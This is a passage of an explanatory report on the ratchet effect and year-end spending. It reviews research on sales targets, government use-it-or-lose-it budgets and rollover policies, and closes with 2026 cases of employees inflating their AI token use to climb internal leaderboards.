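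The records also show how directors set targets, but not whether branches sold more as a result. They therefore cannot establish the conclusion in IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) that comparing peers works better than looking at past performance alone. Artz and colleagues describe later work that comes closer to showing how targets affect performance. At a travel retailer, branches with harder targets performed better when the company used discretionary bonuses to reward them for accepting those targets.

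#### Strong and weak performers

Indjejikian and colleagues, whose account of how a promise would appear in a company's records came up earlier, tested the idea with a survey of bonus plans at 666 companies and business units. Wim Van der Stede, one of the researchers, summarizes the results in LSE's *Target Ratcheting*. Firms treated strong and weak performers differently:

| | After beating the target | After missing the target |
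|---|---|---|
| Well-performing managers | Firms rarely raise the next target | Firms commonly lower it |
| Weaker managers | Firms raise the next target | Firms rarely lower it |

Weaker managers face the familiar ratchet, in which targets rise easily and fall with difficulty, while stronger managers face the reverse. Van der Stede therefore calls the maxim that one should never overshoot a target "only half true at best." Highly profitable units had easier targets than less profitable ones, and the difference lasted over time, which is consistent with firms rewarding good managers by leaving them some slack.

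This gives a strong performer a good reason not to hold back. A weak performer's position is more troubling, because its target will rise if it improves and won't fall if it doesn't. Firms may be right to expect more of such a unit, but they also penalize the improvement they want. Van der Stede suspects that the arrangement cannot last long for either group. Managers who keep missing their targets lose their jobs, and a business that is doing well today may not be in five years.

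### Whether people hold back

To test for the ratchet effect itself, and not just for ratcheting, researchers look for people who could have done more and stopped.

Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target Ratcheting and Effort Reduction*, studied store managers at a retail company. Managers who were ahead of their sales targets after three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, which is consistent with trying to avoid a harder target the next year.

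A manager might also slow down near the end of the year because this year's bonus is secure, rather than to keep next year's target low. At the clothing retailer, staff set each store's monthly targets once a year and gave every employee there the same target, adjusted for working hours. One employee's sales could have had little influence on the next year's target, yet employees still made less effort once the bonus was nearly certain. A slowdown near the end of the year is therefore weak evidence of a ratchet effect unless other evidence distinguishes the two motives.

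#### Trust between a board and a manager

Bol and Lill (2015) compared cooperative banks that shared a pay system but had separate boards, each of which set targets for its own manager. According to Strategic Finance, a magazine for accountants, boards in low-trust relationships carried about 60 percent of a deviation from the profit target into the next target, while those in high-trust relationships carried over about 27 percent. If a bank earned 8 percent against a target of 7 percent, its next target would be 7.6 percent with low trust and 7.27 percent with high trust.

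Bol and Lill looked at managers who had already met their target for the year. Performance in the next quarter fell to 87 percent of the previous quarter's level where trust was low, and rose to 102 percent where it was high. Both groups had met their targets, so a secure bonus alone cannot explain the difference.

The difference in behavior is larger than expected from the updating rule in Weitzman's model. At a discount factor of 0.9, a manager who looks many years ahead would lose 84 percent of the value of an extra unit of profit at an adjustment weight of 60 percent, and 71 percent at a weight of 27 percent. Both losses leave little reason to keep working for extra profit. A manager who thinks only about next year's target would lose 54 and 24 percent, respectively, which fits the behavior better. Either the managers did not look far ahead, or trust affected their effort in ways that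 had little to do with how targets were updated. Effort may also affect trust, since boards may come to trust managers who never coast.

In *Determinants of the ratchet effect*, Brück, Knauer and colleagues surveyed bank employees about similar questions and found that an employee's attitude to risk was one factor that mattered.

#### Salespeople at a Chilean beverage company

The most detailed measurement comes from CCU, Chile's largest producer and distributor of beverages. Bojilov and colleagues studied its sales force of roughly 600 people, whose pay depended heavily on how their sales compared with a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set these goals as they saw fit. Some raised a salesperson's goal sharply after a good month, and others hardly reacted. The company then moved everyone to one published formula:

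goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year

The new rule was written into labor contracts, so salespeople had good reason to believe that it would last. It meant less ratcheting for those whose supervisors had ratcheted heavily and more for the others. Bojilov and colleagues compared how sales changed in the two groups. When ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between supervisors, sales rose by an average of 19 percent.

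Going from no ratcheting to some ratcheting did twice as much damage as going from an average level to a high one. An allocator who only softens a harsh updating rule may therefore gain less than expected. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, but they treat this as an upper limit because they do not think a company could do it in practice.

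The formula itself ratchets quite strongly. If a salesperson sells 100 extra cases in March, the goals for April, May and June rise by 25, 15 and 10 cases, and the goal for the following March rises by 50. The later goals together go up by the full 100. Daily sales from 2017 to 2019, when everyone worked under this formula, show people slowing down as they approached the goal:

| Sales so far this month, as a share of the goal | Daily sales compared with days when the share was below 80% |
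|---|---|
| 80–90% | 8.3% lower |
| 90–100% | 11.8% lower |
| 100–110% | 18.1% lower |
| 110–120% | 23.4% lower |
| Over 120% | 27.0% lower |

Some of this slowdown may have other causes. The commission stopped rising at 125 percent of the goal, which gave people near that point less reason to sell. After a very good first half of the month, a salesperson's customers may also have had full storerooms. But sales began to fall before people reached the goal, when they still had commission to gain, so securing a bonus does not fully explain the slowdown.

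Other evidence from the company supports the ratchet explanation. In a 2017 document for negotiations with management, union leaders described the goal system as a "brake on sales", and one salesperson said, "I just meet the goals." In an earlier experiment there, Brahm and Poblete lowered salespeople's goals for one type of product and raised them for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more of the product with the lower goal, because extra sales of it now paid better, while those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily did the opposite.

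The salespeople responded to the new formula immediately, and those with more education responded no differently from the rest. Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, they had spent years learning how their goals worked.

CCU is a favorable place to find a ratchet effect because it dominates its market, so its salespeople have few similar employers to move to. Bojilov and colleagues mention research that found no ratcheting in agricultural contracts, a more competitive setting. But experiments by Bellemare and Shearer also found the effect among tree planters, who reduced their effort by about 20 percent when they learned that their employer might adjust the rate per tree based on their productivity or earnings.

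### When a higher target is easier to meet

Most of the people who held back in these studies were salespeople, store managers or manual workers. In *The Ratchet Effect*, the analysis of nine annual surveys that rejected the ratchet effect, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer asked whether senior managers also hold back. Their argument is partly about what earlier tests had measured.

The usual test checks whether targets rise after good performance. When they do, researchers often conclude that managers have a reason to hold back. But suppose two managers each beat a target of 100 by 10, and both get a new target of 110. The first was lucky and expects to produce only 105 next year, too little to meet the new target. The second has found a better way of working and expects to produce 125. This manager had almost no slack when the old target was set, but now has 15. The usual test does not distinguish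 between the two cases, although the company has punished the first manager and rewarded the second.

Companies have a reason to reward managers who would otherwise hide lasting improvements. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, describe theory's prediction that able managers have higher targets but find them easier to meet.

Researchers can also test whether managers who beat one target tend to beat the next. If they do, the company has probably not built the whole improvement into the new target. According to the abstract in LMU Munich School of Management's *Accounting Research Workshop (ARW)* (2021), this works better than looking at the targets themselves but can still be inconclusive. For instance, a manager may have beaten the second target only by working much harder.

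The new test uses managers' own reports, collected from year to year, of how difficult their targets are. Managers have a reason to hold back if good performance leads to a target they find harder. If the new target seems easier to them, good performance helps their bonus both this year and next. The model behind the test requires only that companies keep to a predictable way of turning results into new targets, not that they promise specific targets years ahead.

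In the surveys, managers who had done well found their new targets easier, even though the targets had risen. This pattern was stronger where managers who had done well had more private information about the future, and where long-term promises were more credible. Both differences are what one would expect if companies were rewarding managers for information and keeping their promises.

The result agrees with the survey of 666 entities, and it weakens any study that infers a ratchet effect from rising targets alone. For example, the figures from the travel company cannot show whether its branch managers had reason to hold back. The evidence from CCU does not have this weakness, because Bojilov and colleagues measured sales as well as goals.

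The test relies on how managers feel about their targets, and a good year may make them confident enough to call any target easy. It also measures managers' incentive to hold back, not whether they do. A company could treat good managers well on average while some of them still delayed a sale in December because they didn't trust the good treatment to continue.

Kim and colleagues collected the earnings targets used to set chief executives' bonuses at 630 large listed American firms from 2006 to 2014. When a firm had an unusually good third quarter, its fourth quarter was often unusually weak. The pattern was strongest for moderately difficult targets, which executives can most easily influence. Chief executives may have held back to keep next year's target from rising, but they may also have shifted profits between years through the accounts. Either could produce the same quarterly figures,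 so the figures do not show that anyone worked less.

The different results may also reflect different jobs. A salesperson at CCU has goals set by a formula, or by a supervisor with a simple habit, so every extra case sold affects a later goal. A senior manager can explain a result to people who know the business and expect to work with the manager for years. If so, the ratchet effect should be largest where goals are updated most mechanically and units have the least chance to explain their results.

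### Spending to keep a budget

Nearly all of this research is about sales and profit targets. Van der Stede mentions the common belief that managers must spend a budget or lose it, but the survey of 666 entities covered earnings targets and did not test that belief. It is hard to test using company accounts, because an unnecessary purchase looks much like a necessary one.

*Real Earnings Management in Sales* reports on a survey about how likely companies were to make their sales staff take short-term measures when earnings were under pressure. Some sales leaders anticipated this and spent their budgets early so that upper management could not take the money back. They did so to protect the current year's money rather than the next year's budget. An allocator who cuts budgets partway through the year can therefore cause a rush to spend long before the year ends.

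## Government budgets and year-end spending

Governments publish far more about their budgets than companies do. In the United States, anyone can look up when a federal agency signed a contract and for how much, which makes public spending a good place to test whether units waste money to keep their budgets. Units gain from this only if their next budget is based on what they spent before.

### Whether budgets follow past spending

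Lee and Plummer (2007), in *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, studied 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. When a district overspent its budget, the next budget tended to rise. When it underspent by the same amount, the next budget fell, but by less. The pattern held for teaching costs and was stronger for all other costs.

Suppose that in a hypothetical district, overspending by 5 raises the next budget by 3, while underspending by 5 lowers it by 1. If the district overspends by 5 one year and underspends by 5 the next, its budget ends up 2 higher, even if its needs haven't grown. This asymmetric ratchet rewards overspending more than it penalizes saving. Federal agencies may not legally exceed their appropriations, so for them only the size of the cut for underspending matters.

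Lee and Plummer found more ratcheting where school districts faced less competition and voters had less influence. Growing enrollment alone would not obviously explain that pattern. School boards may still have had good reasons to raise budgets after an overspend, since a district with more pupils than it expected will probably have them the next year too.

*Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances*, the study of the fifty largest US cities, found a similar asymmetry in revenue budgets. These forecast what a city will collect, so the study is weaker evidence about spending. The 0.59 percent rise after a good year was statistically significant, but the 0.21 percent cut after a bad one was not. A city may raise its forecast after a good tax year simply because it expects high revenue to continue, although the results barely changed after controls for population and economic growth.

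The pattern also changed before mayoral elections, when cities raised their revenue budgets after a bad year but no longer did so after a good one. Politicians seem to have adjusted the forecasts to suit themselves, which a simple updating rule would not capture. The study's one link to spending is that cities that collected more than planned also tended to spend more than planned in the same year.

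In *Budget ratcheting and performance*, Callahan, Waymire and West (2011) compared two predictions of spending by clinical departments in 23 US Army hospitals from 2004 to 2006. One assumed that budgets ratchet, and the other used a benchmark adjusted for the department's specialty and how ill its patients were. Actual spending was closer to the ratcheting prediction. Within a certain range, departments generally performed better as funding got tighter, so some of them probably had slack.

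### Whether saving leads to a cut

In November 2004, Steven Kelman of Harvard asked an email list of public management specialists what happens to an agency's budget after it saves money. Kelman had found that US officials widely expected that saving $10 million would reduce their budget by $10 million the following year. Jones (2005) published the replies in *Outyear Budgetary Consequences of Agency Cost Savings*, and no respondent could name a study that settled the question.

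Fred Thompson of Willamette University called the belief that unspent money shrinks an agency's next budget an urban legend. At the large federal agency Thompson knew best, officials drew up each budget during the previous fiscal year, and it became law well before that year's books closed. Money left over on September 30, the last day of the federal fiscal year, was discovered too late to affect the budget that started on October 1.

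This argument assumes that Congress passes appropriations on time. Candreva (2020), in *A Critical Look at “Use or Lose”*, found that annual defense appropriations were late in 80 percent of the fifty years to fiscal 2020, by an average of 68 days. By then, the year-end balances may be known. Leftover money could also affect the budget after next. Commands within the Navy also allocate money. Five to seven layers of command can separate the Navy's leaders from the person who signs for spare parts, and any of them can move money away from an office that did not use it.

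Candreva also found documented cuts. For fiscal 2019, Congress took about $1.09 billion from the military's operation and maintenance accounts for past underspending and another $263 million for underspending it expected. It also cut personnel accounts by $301 million for past underspending.

Candreva's other figures allow a rough guess at the adjustment weight. From 2015 to 2019, the active forces left an average of $800 million a year, or 0.4 percent of their operating money, uncommitted on September 30. More goes unused later, as contracts turn out cheaper than expected or units cancel orders, and the total never spent is about $4 billion a year. The weight could be more than one if Congress based its $1.09 billion cut on the first amount, or about a quarter if it used the total. The cut was only about half a percent of a budget of roughly $200 billion.

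The specialists on the list had different experiences. Richard Dawe, who had managed Navy budgets, thought leftover money would "almost surely" lead to a budget cut. Jones had seen cuts sometimes but not always, and suspected that good relations with the people who control the budget made the difference. Robert Behn of Harvard doubted that research would change anyone's behavior. A few examples are enough to make managers believe that unspent money leads to cuts, and a slightly cautious manager will then spend it whether or not a cut is likely.

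### Saving for emergencies when money expires

Spending can surge at the end of the year even if everyone knows the next budget will stay the same. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explained why with a model of an agency that cannot predict its needs. In the model, unspent money expires at the end of the year, and each extra dollar spent within any part of the year does less good than the one before.

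Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 for two half-years. Each half-year is equally likely to be quiet or busy, and the agency learns which only when the half-year begins. In a quiet half-year, the last dollar spent is worth 25 divided by the amount spent. In a busy one, it is worth 75 divided by the amount spent. Ideally, the agency would spend 25 in a quiet half-year and 75 in a busy one, because the last dollar would then be worth exactly a dollar. A budget of 100 covers this on average.

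If the first half-year is quiet, the agency spends 33. It would like to stop at 25, but any savings may expire unused. At 33, the last dollar is worth 75 cents, the same as the expected value of one more dollar in the second half. If the first half-year is busy, the agency spends 60 by the same reasoning.

| First half-year | Spent in first half | Left for second half | Worth of the last dollar if second half is quiet | Worth of the last dollar if second half is busy |
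|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 33 | 67 | $0.38 | $1.13 |
| Busy | 60 | 40 | $0.63 | $1.88 |

On average, the agency spends 47 in the first half of the year and 53 in the second. In one year out of four, both halves are quiet, and the agency spends 67 in the second half when 25 would have been right. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful if the last dollar spent is worth less than it costs society to provide. By that definition, this agency wastes money in every quiet second half.

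The agency in the example holds back money for emergencies, as a household does, and if none comes, it spends the money on the best thing left on its list. It does so without laziness, dishonesty or fear of a cut. The surge depends on uncertainty as well as the deadline, because an agency that knew its needs in advance would plan for them from the start and have no reserve to spend in September.

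Liebman and Mahoney mention that a ratchet effect could strengthen the urge to spend, but they leave it out of their model. They also assume that Congress and the agency agree on what spending is worth, so their estimates don't account for padding or perquisites.

### The last week of September

To test the model, Liebman and Mahoney analyzed 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of the spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. Spending surged at every major agency.

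Spending on construction work, office furniture and computer systems surged the most in that week, since agencies need them regularly and can choose when to order. Fuel spending hardly surged, because an agency may not use this year's money to buy next year's gasoline. Weapons spending did not surge much either, because weapons purchases take a long time to plan and often have more flexible funding.

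A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the researchers that every September 30 at 9 p.m., just after the fiscal year ended on the East Coast, someone would call to ask whether the officer could use some money in the three hours left. Consistent with this account, spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts under $100,000, which need less oversight, rose by 75 percent on the last day of the fiscal year.

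#### Whether late projects are worse

A year-end surge in spending does no harm if agencies buy useful things, so Liebman and Mahoney examined the quality of 686 large federal information technology projects, with planned spending of $130 billion. The government rated each project from 0 to 10 based on its cost, its schedule and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. On average, money committed that week went to projects that scored one point lower.

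A few very large failures account for part of the gap. Projects rated below 4 received 49 percent of last-week spending, compared with 9 percent of spending in the rest of the year, but they made up only 11 percent of last-week projects and 6 percent of the others. The difference came entirely from the information officers' judgments, as the cost and schedule scores did not differ significantly. However, agencies can easily inflate those two scores by resetting a milestone after missing it.

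Officers who had arrived within the past three years were less likely to remember the rush in which late projects began, but they gave those projects similarly low ratings, so memories of the rush probably don't explain the ratings. The ratings also fell by about as much when the researchers compared projects from the same contracting office, so the results don't seem to come from badly run offices that leave everything until September.

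Candreva objects that lower quality is not the same as waste, because a competent manager funds the best projects first and the last ones will therefore be worse. Liebman and Mahoney considered this explanation too. If agencies worked through a fixed list, they would have no reason to spend much more at the end of some years than others. But agencies' share of spending in the last week varied about 50 percent more than in other weeks, as one would expect if they were spending whatever money emergencies had not used.

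The ratings still do not show how much money the government lost, since a project that scores 5 may be worth its cost and a well-run project that scores 9 may have been unnecessary. Late contracts were also rushed. The share that attracted only one bid in a competitive tender rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of about 20 percent. Some of the projects might therefore have been good ideas that needed more time.

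### Stockpiles at Army hospitals

If year-end purchases are pure waste, spending should return to normal in October. If they replace purchases the agency would have made later, spending should fall below normal until it has used up the extra stock.

Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West (2007), in *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets*, found the second pattern at 31 US Army hospitals over five years. Newswise, a press-release service, gives the monthly averages:

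| Month | Average spending |
|---|---|
| October, first month of the fiscal year | $5.3 million |
| November | $5.6 million |
| December to August | $6.1–6.9 million |
| September, last month of the fiscal year | $7.7 million |

The hospitals bought mainly drugs and medical supplies that they would have needed anyway, and then drew on that stock. Spending was $1.2 million above the normal monthly level of $6.5 million in September and a combined $2.1 million below normal over the next two months, so the stockpile explains only part of the autumn dip. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that managers also build a reserve at the start of each year and release it as the year becomes more predictable, as the agency does in Liebman and Mahoney's model.

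Stockpiled drugs can expire and supplies take up space, but a hospital wastes much less by filling its storeroom than by buying furniture it does not need. Balakrishnan acknowledged that the data did not show whether the uneven spending hurt the hospitals' finances.

Behn saw the same thing at a city garage, where staff had piled new tires in every corner at the end of the fiscal year. The city's vehicles would eventually use the tires, so the garage had in effect carried money into the next year without permission. Because it had also used up its budget, its accounts would not show that it had money to spare. Stockpiling thus protects a unit from both losing unspent money at year-end and having its budget cut, and the purchase alone does not show which the manager had in mind.

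Stockpiles are more harmful if nobody uses them. *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending* (Fichtner and Michel 2016) describes a Missouri state audit which found that agencies had built up inventory at the end of the year and were slow to use it. Employees told the auditor they were worried that unspent money would lead to budget cuts.

The people who handle federal money worry more about the surge than Behn does. In a 2007 survey by Michael McPherson, which Fichtner and Michel cite, 95 percent of the Defense Department's finance and contracting staff saw a problem with year-end spending. The survey does not show what the problem was or how much of the money was wasted. Contracting staff have to process the September orders, so a rush is a problem for them even if every purchase is sensible.

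### The record September of 2025

The surge has continued since. The Pentagon spent $93.4 billion on grants and contracts in September 2025, more than any federal agency in any month since at least 2008, according to *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities*, from the spending watchdog Open the Books. It spent $50 billion of this in the last five days of the month, according to WCBM's *After vowing to cut wasteful spending, Trump DOD breaks records*, a news report on the same analysis.

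September 2025 looks much less unusual as a share of the year's spending. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts the department's unclassified contracts for the year at $521 billion. September's $93.4 billion is about 18 percent of that, or slightly less excluding grants. In Fichtner and Michel's data for 2003 to 2015, September averaged 16.4 percent of the Pentagon's annual contract spending. The record therefore mostly reflects a larger budget, since the Pentagon's tendency to spend about twice its monthly average in September has hardly changed.

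Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that civilian agencies committed $277.2 billion to contracts, including $103.6 billion, or 37 percent, in the last quarter. That share was partly due to a drop in third-quarter spending, which fell by about 25 percent, to $63 billion, as the new administration canceled contracts and changed its policies. If third-quarter spending had stayed at the previous year's level, the last quarter's share would have been about 35 percent, still far above the 25 percent expected if spending were spread evenly over the year.

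The Trump administration caused some of the delay. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Funds Lurch at Erratic Pace Through Trump's Roadblocks* (2025) notes that the administration was still holding up billions of dollars a week before the deadline. *New Data Show Trump Administration's Illegal, Targeted Withholding of Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington research institute, found that the delays fell mainly on programs the administration wanted to cut or abolish. An agency that receives its money in August has to spend it late in the fiscal year, even if it has little fear for its next budget.

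The previous year, fiscal 2024, is easier to interpret. Civilian agencies committed $13.1 billion in its last four days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contractors Prepare to Weather Uncertain New Fiscal Year Start* (2025). That was about 4.5 percent of the year's total in 1.1 percent of the time. The Pentagon publishes its contract data after a 90-day delay, so its detailed figures for September 2026 will not appear until around the new year.

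### Letting agencies keep what they save

Rollover removes the year-end deadline for spending. In the two-period example, an agency with a quiet second half could save its spare money for a busy period next year instead of spending it on something worth 38 cents for each dollar spent.

Letting agencies roll over unspent money works only if the allocator doesn't cut their later budgets to offset it. If Congress lowers next year's budget by a dollar for every dollar an agency carries over, the agency gains nothing by saving and will spend everything as before. Liebman and Mahoney prove that if Congress can commit to a budget policy in advance, the best policy is to give the agency the same new budget regardless of how much it has saved.

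#### The Justice Department

The US Department of Justice has had special permission since 1992 to move some of its unspent money into a fund for computer systems and similar purchases. Liebman and Mahoney compared its technology spending with its other spending, and with both kinds at other agencies:

| Share of annual spending in the last week | Technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4% | 9.3% |
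| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, technology purchases surged 3.6 percentage points more than other purchases, while at the Justice Department they surged 5.9 points less. The 9.5-point difference is the estimated effect of rollover. Greater discipline among the department's managers is unlikely to explain it, since they still rushed their other spending in September.

There is much less evidence on whether rollover improves quality. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week of the year. It had the highest rating, but one project is too few to establish an improvement.

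The department moved $1.8 billion into the fund between 1994 and 2006. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn complained that it should have returned the money to taxpayers. Agencies are reluctant to save because a successful rollover program produces a large, visible balance that can attract this kind of complaint.

#### What rollover might be worth

Liebman and Mahoney adjusted their model to reproduce the year-end surge in spending and the fall in quality seen in the federal data, then simulated letting agencies roll over unspent money into the next year. In the simulation, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13 percent and still get the same value from its spending. The estimate applies to the kind of spending in the model, which resembles federal contracts, and not to salaries or pensions. Contracts made up about 15 percent of federal spending in 2009.

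Weaker versions of rollover achieved much of this gain:

| Policy | Share of the gain from full rollover |
|---|---|
| One extra month to spend leftover money | 41% |
| Two extra months | 66% |
| Four extra months | 90% |
| Full rollover, with a 25% chance that Congress keeps its promise | More than 50% |

In the model, an agency given an extra month to spend its old budget can spend the money on whatever is most useful. It receives its new budget on October 1 and can use that for emergencies, so it no longer needs the old money as a reserve. The extra month therefore does not simply move the rush from September to October.

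Even a doubtful promise that the agency can keep unspent money is worth a lot, because the alternative is to spend the money on something of little value. In the example, the last dollar spent after two quiet half-years buys something worth 38 cents. A dollar at the start of a new year is worth about a dollar on average, so the agency should save it if the chance of keeping it is better than 38 percent. If the purchase is worth less than 38 cents, a lower chance is enough.

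The same reasoning counts against letting agencies keep only half of their savings, since they would still buy anything worth more than 50 cents on the dollar. Washington State nevertheless chose this arrangement in 1997 and gave the other half to education. Behn thought this was politically clever, because legislators who wanted to end the program would have to take money from schools. An agency may save more if it trusts that it can keep half than if it is allowed to keep everything but expects to lose the money in the next recession.

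South Carolina let agencies carry savings forward in the late 1990s, then took back all the accumulated money during the 2001 recession. Liebman and Mahoney suggest that Congress could more credibly promise to let agencies keep their savings if it left the carried-over amounts out of the standard budget tables. That would weaken oversight, which a critic like Coburn would object to.

Rollover has had mixed results elsewhere. According to Fichtner and Michel, Britain allowed departments to carry money over from 1998, with little effect on the year-end surge. Canada allowed departments to carry over 5 percent, and an audit still found high spending at the end of the year, although it was part of the annual plan. In a survey of Oklahoma agency officials, 72.5 percent thought rollover reduced wasteful spending, while 12.5 percent worried that using it would lead to cuts. These programs differ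 in how much money agencies may keep and whether agencies trust that they can keep it, so a failure in one country does not show that rollover can't work.

If a department pools the savings of all its offices, each office still loses whatever it doesn't spend. Fichtner and Michel therefore propose a trial in which each office has its own rollover account.

### Telling the two motives apart

Open the Books attributes the September rush partly to fear of a smaller budget the next year. The surge alone cannot confirm this, since expiring money and uncertain needs are enough to produce one. Candreva describes several further causes:

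- Congress often passes budgets late. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay adds about one percentage point to the last week's share of spending.
- Superiors keep reserves. If each of five layers of management holds back 3 percent, the manager at the bottom starts the year with only 86 percent of the money, and the rest arrives late.
- Federal law forbids agencies to spend more than they have, but also forbids them to withhold money deliberately. A manager may aim to spend every dollar simply to stay within both rules.
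- Statistics record a contract on the day an agency signs it. A year of cleaning services that starts in September looks like a burst of spending, even though the cleaners come every week.

To separate fear of a cut from the deadline, researchers would need to compare units that face only one of them:

| | Next budget follows past spending | Next budget does not depend on past spending |
|---|---|---|
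| **Unspent money expires** | Both motives | Deadline only |
| **Unspent money rolls over** | Fear of a cut only | Neither |

Most federal agencies are probably in the top left cell, where the motives cannot be told apart. The Justice Department's technology fund is closest to the bottom left cell, because Congress could still have reduced the department's budget after seeing the balance. The department's surge in technology spending nearly disappeared, which suggests that the deadline mattered more than fear of a cut. But this evidence covers only one department and one kind of spending, and the department's managers may have trusted Congress more than most.

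For the top right cell, researchers could look at programs in their final year, which have no next budget to protect, or at schools that receive a fixed amount per pupil. If their year-end spending surges as much as everyone else's, fear of a budget cut adds little to the surge.

Thompson's point about timing suggests another test. Suppose a budget office settles next year's figures in July, using spending up to the end of June. A manager who fears a cut should hurry to spend before the end of June, whereas one who only wants to avoid losing unspent money can wait until September. Contract records already give purchase dates, but researchers would also need to know when each allocator looks at the accounts, how much each office had left at that point, and what happened to its next budget. Stock records would also help show whether the office used what it bought.

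## How staff used AI allowances at companies in 2026

In early 2026, several large technology companies had rankings of how much their employees used AI. Some employees ran AI tools on needless work to raise their figures, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". By the summer, after receiving the bills, many companies were limiting AI use instead of encouraging it. In the reported cases, employees hoped to gain from the high use itself, not from a bigger allowance later. The waste can still look like a ratchet effect because each employee was in effect a unit with an AI budget.

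AI companies increasingly charge by the token, a small piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion article in Fortune (Cohen, 2026), puts the price at $2 to $8 per million tokens. A typical office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month. An AI agent that reads files, checks figures and retries failed steps uses far more. It can also keep running while the employee does something else, which makes tokens much easier to waste than most things a company buys.

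### Rankings that rewarded high use

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees and gave top users titles such as "Token Legend", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that would have cost $1.4 million.

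Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to move up a leaderboard of token use, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Engineers at Meta told *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, that people near the top produced wasteful, throwaway work. One suspected that Meta wanted the extra use anyway, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model.

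The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down and the company had not asked them to.

Amazon had an internal leaderboard, Kirorank, based on activity on Kiro, its software development platform. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reports that employees used MeshClaw, an internal tool, to create agents for non-essential tasks so that managers would see them using AI more. In May, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Treadwell said the leaderboard had been built with good intentions but had created extra costs.

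Amazon says that employees created Kirorank as a test project and that the company never approved it. It also denies requiring teams to use AI or treating usage as a measure of performance, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. Several employees nevertheless feared that managers were watching their figures (Fortune, 2026). Such a belief can change what people do even if it is wrong, as with federal managers who fear a budget cut.

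A fairly new engineer at Microsoft who was worried about job security told Gergely about several ways to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes of features only to throw them away.

Salesforce went further by showing engineers a minimum expected spend, which in one week in spring was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, two AI coding tools. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending. According to Gergely, many worked out how much spending would put them slightly above average and used enough tokens to reach it. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even though nobody's allowance has changed. Factory workers in the old studies of output restriction did the opposite and collectively kept their output low.

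In all these cases, people did the gaming. The agents at Meta and Amazon ran pointless tasks because employees assigned them, and none of the reports describes an agent trying to get a larger budget for itself. Agents can also waste money by mistake. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Maxio, a software company, spent $1,000 on a weekend coding project and blamed part of the waste on the agent's errors.

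#### Why companies encouraged it

IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes the practice as an attempt to get staff to discover valuable uses of AI that managers could not identify in advance, so some experiments that produced nothing useful may have been part of the plan. But ranking staff by tokens counts a cost as an achievement, and an employee who finds a way to do the same work with fewer tokens drops down the list.

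Shopify, which sells software to online shops, seems to have avoided most of this. It built a leaderboard in 2025, but its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were building, which would have been awkward for anyone who had used tokens just for show. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it can cut off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm that they meant it. This is Thawar's own account, but it fits with what managers at the Irish companies said, that padding was harder when the people reviewing a budget understood the work.

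### Uber's overspent budget

In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used its entire annual AI budget in about four months. Uber had encouraged staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked their usage, according to The American Bazaar.

The ranking may have led to some waste, but the overrun does not show how much. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Even if every engineer had used AI only for necessary work, the budget could have run out early. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending was becoming "harder to justify" because it was difficult to connect to more useful features for customers. He was questioning what the company got for its money, a concern that could have arisen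 even if employees had used AI in good faith.

Prices also changed. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’* reports that spending at Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved it to token-based pricing in May. The new pricing probably caused most of that increase, since employees are very unlikely to have changed their habits overnight.

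Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to a company spokesperson cited in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limits are separate, so someone who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month, though some accounts describe the limit as $1,500 per employee in total. Employees can ask to exceed a limit, and Uber decides case by case.

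### From rewards to limits

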